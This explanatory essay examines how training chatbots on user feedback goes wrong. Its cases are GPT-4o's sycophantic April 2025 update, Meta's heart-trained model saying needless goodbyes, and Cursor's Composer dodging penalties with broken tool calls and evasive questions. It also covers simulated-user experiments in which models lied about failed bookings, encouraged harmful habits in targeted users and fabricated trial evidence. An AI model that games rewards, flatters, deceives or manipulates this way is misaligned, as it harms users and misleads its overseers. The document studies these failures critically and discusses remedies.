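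Very few users react to messages. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The mix of conversations that users rate can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, points out that as models improve, users may leave fewer ratings about basic failures. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings, even if people used the model in the same way.

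Users rate single replies, so a reward model can't easily separate hearts given for the reply from hearts given for the topic or something earlier in the conversation. Han and colleagues tested the effect of training without pairs by taking Anthropic's public comparisons, keeping one reply from each pair and marking it good or bad. A reward model trained on this data ranked replies only about 3% less accurately than one trained on whole pairs. But hired labelers had compared both replies before the researchers split them up, so the test measures the effect of removing the pairs, not the difference between labelers and users.

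A policy also has more information about a user than about a labeler. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues observe that a policy usually has no information about the labeler who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on labelers in general. A user who rates a chatbot has revealed a good deal about themselves in their messages. Anthropic's early labelers were an intermediate case because they wrote their own messages.

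### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

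OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

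Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Invented numbers can show how harmless steps might add up to a harmful one. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 1 higher on a thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply's overall advantage is

w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.5

If 20% of the starting model's replies are flattering and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives these shares:

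| Weight on thumbs, w | Advantage of flattery | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 3% |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | 13% |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | 40% |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 75% |

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves flattery rarer than it was before training, but raising it to 0.4 makes flattery twice as common as it was before training. Any change that weakens the primary reward has the same effect as raising w, even if the change doesn't involve user feedback.

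The share of the problem due to user feedback is unknown, because OpenAI hasn't published its real rewards or weights, or the result of repeating the training without the thumbs signal. OpenAI says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

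It isn't clear how new the signal was. Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used its thumbs data in this way, after collecting it for years. But OpenAI's first account describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so it may have used the data before in some less direct way.

Signs of trouble also appeared before the update. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The update was released in late April, so it can't have caused those people's conversations with ChatGPT.

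### Why the tests before launch looked good

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of people. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that these users liked the new version. OpenAI's automatic tests also had generally good results, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy.

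Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and several testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test came closest in this case to a check with new evaluators, since it showed people the new policy's replies. The result suggests that users really did approve of the replies, and that the reward signal wasn't simply wrong about what they liked. But the published account doesn't separate ratings of sycophantic replies from ratings of the update's other changes. The test also had the same weakness as the training signal, because both relied on quick reactions from the same kind of people.

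A/B tests can push a model toward pleasing users even if the training reward doesn't include clicks, because companies keep the versions that do well. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* estimates that this pressure is weak, at about one bit of information per proposed update, and says it had probably not done much to shape models by the time of writing. A reward model that scores every reply in training can apply much more pressure.

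OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try models early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Some users remained strongly attached to GPT-4o after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI brought it back when people complained about its replacement, GPT-5. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying this attachment was stronger than people's attachment to earlier technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 some users who feared losing the model were building their own versions. None of these people were asking for the April 25 version,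 so their attachment is little evidence about sycophancy in particular, but it suggests that a company can face real pressure to keep a model it has reasons to replace.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's account is more informative because it gives the weights and compares otherwise identical training runs. Users of its chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning. When the share of replies that a new user hearted was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in their second week were 8% higher.

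They trained a reward model on a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on hired labelers' judgments, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

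| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase in hearts is real but small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. For the version with less weight on hearts, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from below 1% to about 19%.

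The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. They didn't become longer, because the researchers had made sure that length had little effect on the reward model's scores. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The version with the largest weight also began saying goodbye for no reason. It said "bye" turn after turn to a user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

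Users often gave a heart as they left a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy then said goodbye when nobody was leaving. Users did prefer warm farewells, but the preference for premature ones looks like an error in the reward model. However, Han and colleagues don't report how often users gave hearts to the unnecessary goodbyes.

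Goodbyes can explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. Even if the extra goodbyes had remained twice as popular as the average reply, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would have increased hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone. Hearts don't measure whether people were better off for it.

Han and colleagues' model gained up to 28% more hearts, but the version with the 28% gain scored 0.25 lower on helpfulness than the original. These results don't quite support the claim in their introduction that the model maintained its helpfulness and safety. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers would prefer the original model's reply to that version's in about 56% of comparisons. At the smaller weight, they would prefer the original's reply in 52%.

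The reward model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, since users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such examples from the data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

As a remedy, they gave hearts less weight. At a weight of 0.1, they no longer saw the repeated farewells, although "bye" was still nearly three times as common as in the baseline. They also suggested counting the heart reward only when a reply is helpful enough, but didn't test this.

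### Dodged edits at Cursor

Meta's hearts were reactions to earlier models. Cursor uses much fresher feedback to train Composer, a model that edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases a version to users, turns their responses into rewards, and updates the model, sometimes within five hours. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data concern the current policy. Each new version must pass a set of automatic tests before it replaces the old one.

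The account, published in March 2026, reports modest gains in A/B tests. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

Composer uses commands called tool calls to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

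Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets −1, and a broken call gets 0 because the example is discarded. A model that succeeds with probability p gets an average reward of 2p − 1 by attempting the task. This is negative when p is less than one half, so on harder tasks the model gets more reward by making a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, so a broken call also gets −1 and the average reward for an attempt can't be lower.

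The second behavior was harder to correct. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were useful, so Cursor couldn't penalize all of them. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have dropped sharply without a correction. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they don't give the new formula or say how common either behavior became.

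A policy can do less after training without anything having gone wrong. Cursor had earlier trained Tab, a model that suggests code as people type, on live use. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss, as intended.

Both of Composer's dodges came from the rules Cursor used to turn user behavior into a reward, and neither depended on users liking what Composer did. More feedback under the same rules, however recent, would have reinforced the dodges.

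Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks less likely to succeed, because users who are trying to get something done will object. This is a fair point about failures users can see, such as an edit that never arrives, but it applies less well to a bug that surfaces a month later. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and code that is still there after an hour may be wrong. They report no measure of whether the accepted edits were correct.

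### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The product studies leave out experiments that would be dangerous to run on customers. Williams and colleagues ran some of these on users simulated by language models. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with safety training, talked to the simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, retrained the policy on them, and repeated the process.

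In one setting, the user asked for a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Admitting the error tended to bring a low rating. The policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. This resembles the hidden installation error in Lang and colleagues' theory, except that here training on a language model's ratings actually produced the concealment.

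In another setting, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot acting as a therapist and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The policy learned to encourage them within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist, wanted to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained policy called the plan clever.

Most real people would presumably object to such advice, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users respond well to it. Even when those users were 2% of the total, the policy learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the others properly. Because the formula for the optimal policy treats each message separately, disapproval from the other 98% doesn't count against replies that only the 2% receive.

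This requires a way to tell users apart. Suppose that encouragement gains as much reward with a susceptible user as it loses with anyone else. Among users who look alike, it raises the average reward only if more than half are susceptible. If 2% of all users are susceptible, a clue would have to be over 49 times as common among them as among the rest to identify such a group. The simulated profiles contained very clear clues, such as a statement that the user was easily convinced by the therapist.

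The policy could also identify susceptible users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others' only in a preference for red or blue. The policy learned to use this preference to tell them apart. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made many more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

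Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding safety data, but this did little even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. It did improve the policy's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. They had more success using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. With the judge, the policy in the booking task no longer lied about successful bookings, but it discouraged people from booking, which was harder to detect.

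### A simulated juror without the evidence

Williams and colleagues rewarded approval. In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues published *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which rewards a change of belief instead. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The policy played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence. A *simulated* juror, also a language model, heard three arguments but couldn't see the list, and gave a probability of conviction after each one. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, the reward was

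final probability of conviction − initial probability of conviction

The prosecutor's instructions were to be honest. The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps. With a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, the smaller model's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86, which puts the final probability at about 96%. Meanwhile, its made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. With a neutral juror, who started at 50%, it included false information in 73% of trials by the end of training, compared with nearly all trials with the stubborn juror.

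The same model played the juror and later counted the fabrications, when it had the evidence to check them against. Much of the prosecutor's success therefore depended on the juror not seeing the evidence, as it did in the 2024 experiment with reward models that had no access to the story.

The policy may not have recognized all its fabrications as false. Wei and colleagues gave it fabricated claims and asked whether they were true. As training went on, it wrongly accepted more of the same claims. It also did worse when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Training it to spot fabrications made it almost perfect at doing so, but hardly reduced its use of misleading or coercive strategies.

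Penalizing those strategies directly worked better. With a deduction from the reward for each one, the two models used about 55% fewer of them, but their persuasiveness improved by only 26 to 27% during this training. Combining the penalty with examples of honest arguments by a stronger model gave the best compromise, though some misleading strategies remained.

### Simulated listeners and real ones

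Experiments with simulated users can show what a policy learns if people respond in a certain way. Researchers can change one feature, repeat the experiment and test a remedy without putting anyone at risk, but they need other evidence to find out how many people do respond that way. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. For instance, their booking tool always fails, and in another setting harmful choices reliably lead to a good experience. They argue that a small minority of susceptible users would be enough for a policy to learn harmful behavior. That makes the size of the minority less important, but the result still depends on how strong the clues identifying those users are.

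Simulated listeners, like the reward models in earlier cases, can give a high score to something people would reject. One of the strategies that most reliably moved the juror was telling it what to believe, in phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". A language model instructed to report a number may comply with such a demand when a person would resent it. Nobody tested the trained prosecutors on human jurors.

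*Who's in Charge?* provides the closest evidence from real users. It used an AI classifier to look for conversations with Claude that might distort a person's beliefs, judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up at above-average rates. In those that risked distorting someone's picture of reality, the most common cause was Claude agreeing with what the user already believed. This supports the assumption that some real users reward such replies, but it doesn't show that the ratings trained Claude to produce them. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from other users.

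In about 50 of the conversations, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many soon regretted it. In others, users accepted ready-made scripts and replied with words like "perfect". A reward computed at that moment would count the script as a success, even if the user later regretted sending it.

Waiting for a later reaction, as OpenAI plans to do, might help, but Han and colleagues found long-term signals such as retention much harder to predict from individual replies. Retention may also be the wrong goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but in either case a company that trained its model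 for retention would count these users among its most satisfied.
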